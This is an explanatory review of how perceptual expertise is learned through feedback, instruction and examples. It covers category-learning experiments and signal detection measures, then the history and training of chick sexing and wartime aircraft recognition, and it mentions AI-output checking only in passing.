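# Perceptual expertise trained by feedback in chick sexing, radiology and the checking of AI outputs

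## How a skill can be taught by feedback and how it is measured

Perceptual expertise is the ability to sort things by appearance more accurately than an untrained person can. Chick sexers, who separate male from female chicks soon after hatching, have it, and so do radiologists, who read X-rays and other scans for signs of disease. Such experts often cannot say how they do it. One explanation is that they learned by judging many examples and finding out after each whether they were right, though researchers dispute how far either profession learned that way. People who check the outputs of AI systems (overseers) have a similar task, telling sound outputs from flawed ones, and could in principle learn it the same way.

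### Learning from right and wrong answers

In feedback-only training, the learner judges an example and then finds out the right answer, but is never told which features to look at. In an experiment reported in *When instructions don't help* (Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby, 2021), a striped disk appeared in the centre of a screen and stayed until the learner pressed one key for category A or another for category B. The word "Correct" in green or "Incorrect" in red then appeared for half a second, followed by a short blank and the next disk. Nobody told these learners what made a disk an A, so at the start they could only guess. Each learner judged 600 disks in an hour or less.

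The method depends on ground truth, a correct answer someone has established independently of the person judging. For a mammogram this might be a biopsy result, and for a chick, the result of a dissection. Feedback requires an outcome label, which is a record of that answer attached to the example.

In much professional teaching, a teacher or textbook instead names a feature as the sign of a category (a stated cue), such as a rounded bead in male chicks, and the learner looks for it. Learners can also study examples that are already labelled, such as captioned photographs in a field guide, without making their own judgements. Psychologists call this observational training.

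### Measuring how well someone tells two categories apart

Percentage correct can be very misleading when prevalence, the share of cases that belong to the category of interest, is low. (Low prevalence also changes how people search, which is a separate problem.) If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a reader who calls every scan normal is right 99% of the time but finds no tumours. Researchers therefore measure both the hit rate, which is the share of abnormal cases that the reader calls abnormal, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal cases that the reader calls abnormal.

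Both rates rise when a reader becomes more willing to say "abnormal", whether or not the reader has learned anything. Signal detection theory separates this leaning, called response bias, from the ability to tell the categories apart. The theory assumes that every case leaves the reader with an impression of some strength. Impressions from normal cases follow a bell curve, and impressions from abnormal cases follow a second bell curve of the same width that sits further up the scale. The reader says "abnormal" whenever an impression passes a cut-off. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

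d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. For a reader with 80% hits and 30% false alarms, the two points are 0.84 and −0.52, so d′ is about 1.37. Response bias is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves, and it equals half the sum of the same two numbers with the sign reversed. For this reader it is −0.16, a slight tendency to answer "abnormal".

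A more cautious reader might have about 53% hits and 10% false alarms. This reader's d′ is practically the same as the first reader's, because only the cut-off has moved. Yet on a set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases, the first reader scores 75% correct and the second about 72%. If only one case in a hundred is abnormal, the scores become 70% and 90%. Percentage correct therefore ranks the two readers differently depending on the mix of cases.

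An unbiased reader's cut-off lies exactly midway between the two peaks, so d′ can be converted into a percentage of correct answers. With a d′ of 1, the cut-off is half a standard deviation from each peak. About 69% of each bell curve lies on the same side of the cut-off as its peak, so the reader gets about 69% of both the abnormal and the normal cases right.

The area under the curve (AUC) suits studies in which readers rate how suspicious each case looks instead of answering yes or no. A researcher moves the cut-off along the rating scale, plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate, and measures the area under the curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Like d′, the AUC does not depend on where a reader puts the cut-off. If the two bell curves have equal width, each value of d′ corresponds to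 one AUC.

| d′ | Correct answers, unbiased reader, equal mix | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 1.37 | 75% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |

### When stating the rule helps

Rosedahl and colleagues tested whether telling people what separates two categories helps them learn the categories, using disks whose stripes varied in width and tilt. For some of their 58 students, a disk was an A if its stripes were thick and tilted, and otherwise a B. A learner can judge width and tilt separately and then combine the answers. For the other students, a disk was an A if its stripes were "more thick than tilted". That description is accurate, and a machine that measured both quantities could apply it perfectly, but a person has to weigh width against angle before deciding anything. Psychologists call these information-integration categories.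 This report calls them "multiple-feature categories", and uses the term only for categories whose features must be combined before the decision.

Half of the students in each group heard the rule before they began and saw a reminder after every mistake. The others had only the feedback. In the last 50 trials with the plain rule, the instructed students averaged 82% correct and the uninstructed students 65%. With the multiple-feature categories, instructed and uninstructed students both averaged 80%. The researchers also inferred each student's strategy from the pattern of answers. By the end, 13 of the 14 instructed students in the plain-rule task were using a rule of the right form, compared with 3 of the 13 uninstructed students. In the multiple-feature task, most students ended up with a suitable strategy whether or not they had heard it described.

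Because of the covid pandemic, the study recruited fewer than the planned 104 students, but the effect for the plain rule was still large enough to be clear. The gap between the two categories was also narrower in the plain-rule task (4 units) than in the other task (10 units), which is a more serious concern. The researchers argue that the narrow gap cannot explain why uninstructed students did so poorly, because instructed students coped with the same gap and instructions do not improve eyesight. They consider it more likely that few people think of trying the rule "thick and tilted."

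Rosedahl and colleagues explain the whole pattern with a theory called COVIS, which holds that people have two ways of learning categories. One is to try out rules that can be put into words. The other gradually links appearances to responses outside awareness, and verbal rules don't help it. They still see a use for instruction in tasks like reading mammograms. They cite a rule of thumb for radiologists, to refer the patient if there are five or more calcifications in a cubic centimetre of tissue, which does better than chance but much worse than an expert. A novice could start from that rule and learn the rest through practice. Instructions could also direct the eyes to the right part of a cluttered image, which isn't necessary with striped disks. They suggest that teachers explain the parts of a skill that can be put into words and leave the rest to practice.

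### Judging first, or studying the answers

An influential experiment by Ashby, Maddox and Bohil (2002) partly supports the case for making learners commit to an answer. They showed 80 students lines that varied in length and tilt. For some students one feature decided the category (short lines against long ones, for example), while others had to combine length with tilt. Half the students saw the category label before each line and half saw it afterwards. Blocks of training alternated with blocks of testing in which no labels appeared. Students who saw the label afterwards did substantially better when they had to combine the two features, but the order hardly mattered when one feature was enough. Pressing a key during training made no detectable difference, though the students who pressed nothing may well have been answering in their heads.

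This looked like more evidence for two separate ways of learning, but Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015), in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, pointed out that the tasks also differed in other ways. The plain-rule task used one feature and the other task used two. Students made so few mistakes on the plain rule that better training had little room to improve their scores. The distance between the categories also differed between the tasks. The original researchers had tried a harder version of the one-feature task and still found no reliable benefit from feedback, but with only five students in each condition they could easily have missed one.

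Edmunds and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison with 80 people, 20 to a condition. Both tasks now needed two features, and the pairs of categories were closely matched in difficulty and separation. Feedback beat observation by a similar amount in both tasks, and the data favoured "no difference between the tasks" by more than five to one. Feedback also beat observation in a second experiment, with 40 people and an easier two-part rule. These results strengthen the practical advice to let people judge before they see the answer, at least for simple visual categories, but weaken the theoretical claim. The repeats did not test instruction, so they do not affect Rosedahl and colleagues' finding about stated rules.

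Edmunds and colleagues also asked people afterwards how they had sorted the lines. Of those who reported a strategy, 45% described the correct rule in the plain-rule task and none did in the multiple-feature task. People in the multiple-feature task were just as likely to report a strategy, but most described a simple rule that was not the real basis of the categories. An expert may sincerely give a wrong account of a skill, which matters for anyone who hopes to learn the cues by asking.

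The timing of feedback may matter as well. Rosedahl and colleagues cite several studies, including *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003), as evidence that delaying feedback by just a few seconds harms the learning of multiple-feature categories but not of plain rules. This finding calls for some caution because contrasts of this type have a mixed record. In *Disrupting feedback processing interferes with rule-based but not information-integration category learning*, Maddox, Ashby and colleagues (2004) reported that a memory task that interrupted learners after each answer harmed the learning of rules but not of multiple-feature categories. Later critics attributed that result to how far apart the categories were.

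Judging before seeing the answer is not always better. In *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, Corral and Carpenter (2024) taught students to recognise whether a written scenario described a true experiment. Across six studies, with tests from immediately afterwards to a week later, students who classified the scenarios did no better than students who studied them with the answers attached. An explanation of the answer generally helped more than the answer alone. A true experiment can be defined in words, so this fits the view that explanation helps when there is something explicit to explain, but it is little evidence about learning to read X-rays.

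### Why a stated cue needs examples

Even when a stated cue is correct, a student may not know what it looks like. Brooks and Hannah (2006), in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, give the example of lichen planus, a skin disease that medical texts describe as an itchy eruption of violet, polygonal bumps. An experienced physician will hesitate over a bump that is a perfect hexagon, whatever its colour. "Polygonal" here refers to the particular shape of lichen planus bumps, which a student who has not seen the disease does not yet know.

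Brooks and Hannah tested the idea with drawings of two families of imaginary animals, "bleebs" and "ramuses". Students learned to tell them apart by head, body, markings and number of legs. They then classified new animals that fitted the same verbal description but looked quite different, and got 79% right. For other students, each new animal had one feature copied exactly from the rival family, while the other three still matched the correct one. Their accuracy was 42%, worse than guessing. When a fresh group received the list of features in advance, the copied feature lowered accuracy less, from 91% to 81%.

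In a further experiment, the animals had six useful features, but each student's list named only three. A misleading feature lowered accuracy to 80% if it was on the student's list but barely affected accuracy (97%) if it was not, although listed and unlisted features predicted the family equally well. Brooks and Hannah conclude that a stated cue mostly tells learners where to look, and that they learn what the cue looks like from the examples. On this account, teaching by cue lists and teaching by labelled cases are less opposed than usually supposed, and an expert who can recite the textbook cue may still owe most of the skill to the cases.

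### When experience produces reliable intuition

In the laboratory, categories are stable and feedback is always right, but neither is guaranteed at work. Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, known for documenting its successes, set out to find where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they instead agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues that are regular enough to learn, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus, formed since the 1990s, that expertise exists but only under specifiable conditions.

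Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests turned positive, but at first they could not describe how. When interviewers went back over particular cases with them, the nurses described a range of cues, some of which were absent from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers then used these findings to build a course for new nurses. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but any public information that reliably predicted a share price would already be reflected in it.

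People in a profession may be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein draw on a review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because their skill varied by task. Experts cannot reliably tell which tasks they are good at, since an intuition that comes from skill feels much like one that does not. Kahneman and Klein warn against taking confidence as a sign of accuracy.

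Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them were about to develop typhoid. He did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Hogarth and colleagues (2015) later defined the idea more broadly in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*. A learning environment is kind if the information people learn from closely matches the setting where they will apply it, and wicked if it does not. By that definition, a trainee who practises on an enriched set, in which half of the scans are abnormal, and then works in a clinic where one in two hundred is, has trained in a wicked environment, even if every label in the practice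 set was correct.

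## Chick sexing and the dispute over how it is learned

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females as early as possible, because males lay no eggs and cost money to feed. Day-old males and females usually look the same from the outside, and visible differences, such as in the comb, appear only after about a month. A chick sexer can tell them apart on the first day by looking inside the vent, the opening below the tail.

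Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe the job in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, after watching Heimer Carlson, a Californian who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, sort several hundred at a university hatchery. The chicks come in trays of 100, a few hours after hatching. The sexer holds a chick in the left hand, squeezes out its droppings, and uses both thumbs and the right forefinger to turn the vent outwards. This exposes the bead, a bump about the size of a pinhead, which is usually rounded in males and flat or dipped inwards in females. Carlson looked at each bead for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb. Sexers have to decide quickly because turning out the vent puts the chick at risk.

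Opening the vent is a skill in itself. Forsyth (1934), in *Learning to Sex Chicks*, told Canadian beginners that no amount of practice at it was too much. If the vent is not far enough out, the bead stays hidden, and if it is too far out, the intestine slides over everything. Japanese sexers advised learners to "learn to see with your fingers", according to Beeson (1934), in *Chick Sexing*.

### From a Japanese research station to hatcheries abroad

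Kiyoshi Masui, Shigeo Hashimoto and Isamu Ono, researchers at an experiment station in Chiba, developed vent sexing in 1924. Nishio (2019), a Japanese farming researcher, reports that a poultry farmer named Manabu Kojima took their training but struggled at home because many of his female chicks also had ambiguous bumps. Kojima examined 20,000 chicks and wrote a guide to the forms and colours of the bumps, which encouraged Masui and others to refine the method. Early competitors needed 13 minutes to sort 100 chicks, while professionals now take just over three.

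The Zen-Nippon Chick Sexing School offered two-year courses and had trained more than 1,400 sexers by 1934, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017). A Japanese expert, Hikosaburo Yogo, demonstrated the method in North America in 1933. Sexing schools opened in Washington State and in Petaluma, California, the following year, and Carlson was in the first class at Petaluma. In Canada, where nobody was yet fast and accurate enough, an association brought in young Japanese experts. They could sort 5,000 chicks a day with 97% to 100% accuracy, according to Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Chick Sexing News* (1934). British breeders were soon selling day-old females with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% to 97%, according to the newspaper article *Telling Sex of Chicks*.

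In the United States, S. John Nitta, who had learned the craft in a Japanese hatchery, founded the American Chick Sexing Association in 1938 and set up a chain of schools. Second-generation Japanese Americans ran many of the schools and hired other Japanese Americans. By 1950, 90% of the country's chick sexers were Japanese American, according to Pacific Standard.

### The story of a skill that nobody can explain

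*Chicken Sexing and Perceptual Learning as a Path to Expertise*, on the business blog Commoncog, tells the popular story in its strongest form. In this version, a trainee picks up a chick, guesses its sex and drops it into a tray. If the guess is wrong, an expert says "no" but never explains why, because experts do not know how they do it. After thousands of chicks and perhaps two years, the trainee is 98% accurate and cannot explain it either. The blog quotes the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who also writes that chick sexers have little idea how they do it. Pacific Standard calls the sexers' accuracy "a riddle" and says that trainees pick up the patterns through rapid repetition.

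If this is right, chick sexing is a large, successful case of feedback-only training. Whether it is right depends largely on what sexers say about their work. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, writes that "in many cases they have no idea how they make their decisions". He supports this with a passage by R. D. Martin, a sexer who wrote a book on the trade. Martin says that intuition enters into many decisions, and recalls a colleague who said of one chick that there was nothing there but he knew it was a cockerel. The colleague's remark is about difficult chicks, and it implies that he did see something on others.

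Philosophers use the example in an argument about knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a true belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can offer no reasons for it. A sexer who is right 98% of the time but cannot say why seems to fit this description. In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998), Robert Brandom accepts that someone can know things in this way, but argues that it can happen only in isolated cases, among people who mostly do give reasons, because somebody has to be able to recognise the sexer as reliable. A creature that could never recognise reliability in itself or anyone else would resemble a thermometer, which responds correctly to heat without knowing anything.

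Brandom's argument would work just as well with an imaginary sexer. But using real sexers as evidence about how people learn works only if they learned without being told which cues to look for.

### A one-minute lesson

Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied how people recognise objects, first came across the problem in a textbook that reproduced photographs by T. H. Canfield (1941). One column showed the vents of male chicks and the other those of females. Biederman tried on and off for almost twenty years to find the difference and failed. He and Margaret Shiffrar asked other psychologists who had studied the figure, and all but one admitted that they had failed too.

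They then asked Carlson to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male beads bulged outwards and the female beads did not. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Carlson agreed that a sketch of the two shapes captured the difference.

To test whether this one cue could explain much of the skill, Biederman and Shiffrar showed Canfield's 18 photographs to 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. They told the participants that half the chicks were male and asked them to use their intuition, but did not tell them which answers were right. Participants at one university then spent about a minute reading a single page of instructions and judged the photographs again in a new order, while participants at another university judged them again without instruction.

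The first step in the instructions was to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or slightly above. Male genitals would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while female genitals would look either flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Two sketches illustrated each sex.

Five professional sexers, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, judged the same photographs. Biederman and Shiffrar also used Canfield's count of 10,000 chicks to recalculate the scores to reflect how often each type of chick occurs in commercial flocks.

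| Group | Average over the 18 photographs | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

The uninstructed group's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so seeing the photographs a second time did not help. For an unbiased judge, the instructed novices' improvement would correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.5 to about 2.

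The researchers also compared which photographs each group found difficult, by correlating the share of people in each group who got each photograph right. Before instruction, the correlation between novices and professionals was .21. After instruction, the novices largely made mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals, and the correlation rose to .82. This was higher than the correlation between the novices' own scores before and after the lesson (.63).

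One female looked male in the photograph because of the angle of the bead, and all five professionals classified her as male. This is good evidence that the professionals, too, were judging the photographs by the shape of the bead, since someone relying on an overall impression would have had no particular reason to make that mistake.

### Why the novices were not yet chick sexers

The professionals scored 72% on the photographs, but they reported accuracies of over 99% at work, where hatcheries kept careful records because they paid by the number of birds correctly sexed. The professionals never missed the four photographs of the most common types, so they must have got only about 64% of the other fourteen right. The test evidently left out much of what they normally used, so it does not show that a minute's reading is more useful than 24 years of practice.

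The professionals scored low partly because Canfield took the photographs to show rare and difficult types. Four photographs show the most common types, which account for about 61% of real chicks, and four others cover another 23%. The remaining ten cover only about one chick in six. Weighting the scores by how common each type is raised the professionals' score to 84%, still far below their normal accuracy. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the rest of the gap came from working with pictures. A sexer who is unsure about a live chick can vary finger pressure and watch the bead expand and contract. Most of the professionals had reservations about judging from photographs.

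Biederman and Shiffrar say the novices, who had learned only the visual part of the job, would probably not have matched professionals in a hatchery. The second test came straight after the lesson and used the same photographs, so the experiment did not measure retention or performance on new chicks.

The comparison between groups has weaknesses too. The instructed and uninstructed participants came from different universities, so the researchers did not assign individuals at random. Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The uninstructed group should have had 18 people, half of the 36 participants, but the results refer to 16. The untrained novices' score is 60.5% in the results and 62% in the discussion. These problems probably don't account for a gain of more than 20 points, but they make the finer comparisons less certain.

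The experiment's largest gap for the dispute over training is that no group received feedback without instruction. The experiment shows that describing the cue to novices helped them quickly, and that looking again without help did not. It cannot show how novices would have done if told only "right" or "wrong" after each photograph. They might have found the bead themselves within a few hundred trials, or kept looking in the wrong place.

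The cue is also only part of the skill. The professionals said that they looked for the bead but also matched chicks to "types". One said there were 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. The types took years to learn, and Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers need them for the rare chicks whose bead has no clear shape, where some other feature peculiar to the type shows the sex.

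### What teachers and manuals told the learners

Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed the five professionals about their training. None remembered seeing simple diagrams like those on the instruction sheet, and none had ever seen pictures of chick genitals, including one who had attended a special school. They had learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked. Horsey, by contrast, says that training is explicit, with teachers showing and discussing rare or confusing chicks and pointing out the cues, but he cites no source for this.

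Documents from the 1930s nevertheless support Horsey. Fred Beeson, who wrote about poultry for a Canadian magazine, taught himself in 1934 with Masui and Hashimoto's manual *Sexing Baby Chicks*. He thought it impossible to learn from the book alone, but equally unreasonable to try without it. His method was to practise opening the vent, then spend several days looking only for the easy males, and then compare each chick with the book's photographs and descriptions, which covered six types of male and four of female. Two young men from British Columbia who had reached 80% to 90% accuracy told him that students would find it extremely difficult to classify the various formations without the book. Many of Beeson's correspondents suspected that only the Japanese could sex chicks, thanks to some extra sense, but he saw "no mystery to it".

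Other teachers also started with cues. At a sexing school run by Utah's agricultural college, students studied wax models of the bead before they touched a chick, according to the newspaper report *Chick Sexing Is Becoming Popular*. The US Department of Agriculture distributed a pamphlet of directions. In Britain, W. P. Blount's *Sexing day-old Chicks* (1934) had 16 pages of photographs and many drawings. Biederman and Shiffrar were therefore wrong to believe that Canfield's photographs, from 1940 and 1941, were the only pictures of the different types.

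The five professionals may have remembered their training correctly despite these books and classes, because they trained decades after the first manuals, when a hatchery with experienced staff could teach a newcomer at the bench. But a trainee who sees no diagrams may still be told a good deal by the expert. The professionals all knew to look for the bead, and some had words for its shape. It seems unlikely that each discovered this alone from being told "right" and "wrong".

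Sexers probably learned by a mixture of methods in most cases. Someone showed them how to open the vent and where to look, and then they sorted thousands of chicks while an expert corrected them. *Sexing of Baby Chicks Proves Difficult Task*, another newspaper item of the period, similarly lists expert instruction, practice with thousands of chicks and investigation of errors as requirements. The popular story omits the instruction, and Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment did not include practice with thousands of chicks.

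### Horsey's argument about attention

Horsey tries to explain how a skill can begin with explicit teaching and end as something the expert cannot describe. He first argues that being unable to describe a skill is not unusual, since people recognise chairs, tigers and their friends instantly but cannot say how.

He then argues that recognition which feels immediate can still depend on separate features. His best evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance. But when researchers asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", many said yes, mistaking it for "rose". They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing. In the same way, a sexer might rely on the shape of the bead without being aware of it.

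Research on implicit learning suggests that people can detect regularities without knowing it. Horsey cites experiments by Jiang and Chun (2001) indicating that this happens only when people are paying attention to the relevant information. He suggests that people have evolved a tendency to look at the right features of faces and animals. They have no such tendency with the bead of a chick, so a teacher has to direct their attention to it. Once the learner is looking at the right place, repeated exposure makes the judgement fast and automatic.

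Horsey points out that people kept poultry for thousands of years without learning to sex day-old chicks. This is weak evidence that exposure is not enough, because few of them would have had a reason to turn a chick's vent inside out. Biederman's long struggle with the photographs is more persuasive, because he could not find the difference even though they were labelled. But he was looking at 18 pictures now and then, which is very different from judging thousands of chicks and being told the answer each time.

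Horsey allows that learners can find the cue without a teacher through a great deal of detailed observation, and he supposes that the Japanese pioneers learned this way. His argument implies that learning from feedback alone will be slow when the important feature is small and hidden in a complicated image. Rosedahl and colleagues made a similar suggestion about cluttered medical images. No one appears to have tested the prediction on chicks.

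### How many chicks it takes

Beginners reached moderate accuracy quickly, at least according to the people who taught them.

| Learners | Practice | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at the Utah college | First 100 chicks, after studying wax models | 75–80% in most cases | *Chick Sexing Is Becoming Popular* |
| A good student at the same college | About 5,000 chicks | 90% | *Chick Sexing Is Becoming Popular* |
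| 15 students at an Ontario hatchery | Four days | Six at 90–95%, the rest at 80% or better | Forsyth |
| Three students in British Columbia | Two weeks | 80–83% | Canadian Poultry Magazine |
| Beeson, with the manual | Two weeks, on and off | About 80% | Beeson |
| Five professionals, by their own estimate | 2.4 months on average | 95% | Biederman and Shiffrar |

These figures are rough. Each of the three students in British Columbia took three tests of 25 chicks, and a score of 80% on 75 chicks has a margin of error of about nine points. The teachers were also promoting a new trade, and the magazine named only the successful students.

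Still, it makes sense that 80% came easily. Beeson wrote that about 40% of females still have a noticeable bump at hatching. If every male has one too, a beginner who calls every chick with a bump male and the rest female would be right about all the males and 60% of the females, or 80% of an even mix. Sources disagree about how common ambiguous chicks are. An article by the Australian programme Burke's Backyard, based on Martin's book, puts the share of females with a male-looking organ at 15%, in which case the same rule would give over 92%. According to Mother Earth News, much of the difficulty comes from the males, one in five of which has a small, flat, grooved or otherwise untypical bulb.

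The professionals estimated that the next stage, reaching 95%, took them between 1.5 and 3.5 months, with an average of 2.4. A full-time professional sexes about a million birds a year, or about 200,000 in 2.4 months. Trainees work more slowly, so they must have judged fewer than about 200,000 birds before reaching 95%, and perhaps far fewer. They received even fewer outcome labels if the experts checked only some of their work.

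The professionals took two to six years to reach peak performance, with an average of 3.3. They could generally reach their maximum accuracy within a year, and they spent the additional years learning the very rare types. Canfield's counts show why this takes so long. Two of the male types in his photographs together made up 0.58% of his sample of males, or roughly one in 345 chicks of both sexes. A student who sorts 5,000 chicks will see about 15 of them among thousands of easy ones. A professional would see a type that occurs once in 100,000 chicks about ten times a year.

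Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types, with the important features marked, could shorten those years considerably. A student could see in an afternoon examples that might take months to turn up in a hatchery. They did not test the idea. An album also would not show the live bead moving, and the professionals seem to have felt the lack of that movement when they judged the photographs.

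### Opening the chick, and paying for mistakes

Chick sexing has a definitive outcome label. Inside the body the sex organs are easy to identify, so anyone who doubts a sexer can cut the chick open. When Yogo sorted 100 chicks in six and a half minutes at a convention in Grand Rapids, sceptical poultry experts dissected them and found no errors, according to the newspaper report *Easy to Discover Baby Chicks' Sex*. (A perfect score on 100 chicks is impressive but still compatible with a long-run error rate of up to about 3%.)

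Dissection kills the chick, so sexers used it sparingly. When a bird was ambiguous, the professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed showed it to their colleagues, and dissected it only if they disagreed. They did this immediately, while they still remembered what the bead had looked like. In ordinary training, the expert's opinion was treated as the correct answer. This worked because the experts were over 99% accurate, but a trainee could have learned an expert's mistakes about very rare types.

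Sexers had a strong financial reason to care about the last few percentage points of accuracy. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correctly sexed bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer had to get 35 of every 36 birds right, or 97.2%, to break even. At 95%, the level that took 2.4 months to reach, a sexer would lose about 0.8 cents per bird. At 99.4%, the professionals' average, a sexer handling 960 birds an hour would earn about $7.50 an hour.

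The same incentives could distort the feedback. Some sexers "buried" possible mistakes by calling ambiguous chicks male. Hatcheries usually kill male layer chicks within hours, so a female put in the male tray would go unnoticed unless someone re-examined her, while a male among the females would eventually grow a comb that revealed the mistake. This response bias hid some errors without making the sexer more accurate.

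Sexers also had to guard against a bias toward equal numbers of males and females. If the first 80 chicks in a tray included far more females than males, sexers were tempted to call the doubtful ones male. All five professionals said they resisted this. If they doubted their work, they sorted the whole batch again and almost never changed an answer.

### Sexing chicks before they hatch

Machines can now sex chicks before they hatch. Some analyse a drop of fluid from the egg, and others shine light through the shell or use magnetic resonance imaging. The main motive is to avoid killing billions of male chicks. Germany and France have banned the routine killing of male layer chicks after hatching, and Germany also prohibits killing male embryos from the 13th day of incubation.

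These methods have replaced human sexers in some European hatcheries but not in most of the world. *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations, Animal Welfare* (Spasowska, Ahsan and Batkowska, 2026) reports that vent sexing remains the main technique in commercial layer hatcheries across major markets worldwide. It needs almost no equipment and costs less per chick than any other method. One optical system identifies the sex of brown-layer embryos on day 13 with about 98.8% accuracy, but it works only if males and females have differently coloured down. Some hatcheries avoid vent sexing at lower cost than optical systems by using breeds whose males and females hatch with different colours or wing feathers, which workers can sort with little training.

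The machines are still spreading. In July 2026, The Poultry Site's *Canadian firms launch world's earliest in-ovo egg sexing system* announced a system that works from day four of incubation. A sponsored article on the same site, *Australia's egg industry reaches milestone with first delivery of in-ovo sexed chicks*, reports the country's first commercial delivery. Hatcheries that still rely on vent sexing need people who have had months of supervised practice, and becoming expert takes years.

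## Recognising aircraft and tanks

Wartime aircraft spotters are the other standard example of experts who could not explain their skill. In 1940 Britain expected an invasion from the air, and soldiers and civilians urgently needed to tell German aircraft from British ones. Some aircraft enthusiasts could already do this well, but there were too few of them. According to Horsey's summary of a 1958 paper by Mary Allan, a British psychologist, when the authorities set up training centres, the experts had no idea how they had acquired the skill or how to pass it on.

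David Eagleman tells the popular version of the aircraft spotters' story in his book *Incognito*. The spotters could not explain their strategies, so the British turned to trial-and-error feedback. A novice guessed, an expert said yes or no, and eventually the novices became experts who could not explain the skill either. In *The mystery of expertise*, on his website, he groups spotters with chick sexers as people who learn unconsciously. Eagleman (2011), in *Your Brain Knows a Lot More Than You Realize*, argues more generally that unconscious brain processes often override conscious thought.

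James Gibson, a psychologist who led a research unit in the US Army Air Forces during the war, gives an account of the training in *Motion Picture Testing and Research* (1947) that is close to the opposite of the popular story. He reports that Britain's Anti-Aircraft Command opened the first school for instructors early in 1940, and that learners had manuals with photographs and packs of cards for studying alone. They mostly tried to memorise pictures and silhouettes along with the names. Guessing followed by correction was not a regular part of the early courses. Gibson knew the British courses at second hand, and his remark about guessing also covers the first American ones.

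The claim that Britain trained its spotters by correction alone does not appear to rest on any primary source, though some spotters may well have coached recruits by saying yes and no. The claim may have begun with Allan's paper, but this is a guess. In Horsey's summary, "trial-and-error" describes how the authorities developed the courses, since the experts could not tell them what to teach. A later writer could easily have taken the phrase to describe how the recruits learned.

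### Naming the parts or flashing the whole

Since all aircraft look roughly alike, learners had to memorise them in some detail. Instructors used aircraft designers' terms to describe each plane's wings, engines, fuselage and tail, always in that order, which gave the method its name, WEFT. Gibson thought it had serious faults. It emphasised features that had names, such as "swept back" or "taper", over differences that were hard to put into words. Many of the features that students memorised did not distinguish a plane from similar ones. Vicory (1968) points out in *A Brief History of Aircraft Identification Training* that the usual materials also showed only three silhouettes of each plane, from below, from the front and from the side.

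Samuel Renshaw, a psychologist at Ohio State University, opened a school for spotters and navy instructors in 1942. He projected a plane on a screen for a fraction of a second and asked students to name it. As they improved he shortened the flash, eventually to a seventy-fifth or a hundredth of a second. This was meant to leave no time to inspect the parts, so that students had to learn the whole shape. They also read rows of flashed digits, which Renshaw believed would widen the area over which they could see shapes clearly. Almost anyone could learn to name planes at these speeds, and the demonstrations impressed the US Navy and then the Army Air Forces, which both adopted the method.

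The standard Army Air Forces course covered about 40 aircraft in 30 one-hour lessons. In each lesson the instructor introduced two new planes and discussed their characteristics. He then flashed slides of ten to twenty planes the students had already studied, and they wrote down the names. After each flash he usually gave the right answer immediately and showed the slide again for longer. American cadets therefore learned partly by guessing and finding out the answer, although they also heard descriptions.

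Some instructors thought the flash method was progressive teaching, and others thought it was close to a cult. In August 1943 the Army Air Forces asked psychologists to find out what worked, and Robert Gagné, working with Gibson, ran a series of experiments on cadets in California.

### What the wartime experiments found

Training with brief flashes had little benefit. Three groups of about 160 cadets took the full course, seeing slides for one second, a tenth of a second or a fiftieth of a second. Four instructors each taught one class in every group, so a good teacher could not favour one method. The three groups did not differ reliably on a film test that showed planes in flight. The one-second group did reliably worse than the group trained on the shortest flashes only when slides appeared for a fiftieth of a second, which it had never practised. All three groups did best on slides shown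 for one second.

Practice with flashed digits did not improve aircraft recognition either. One set of cadets spent the first twelve minutes of each of ten lessons reading flashed digits and estimating the number of planes in flashed pictures, while another set spent that time on lectures about military aviation. The first set became better at reading digits, but the two sets recognised aircraft equally well.

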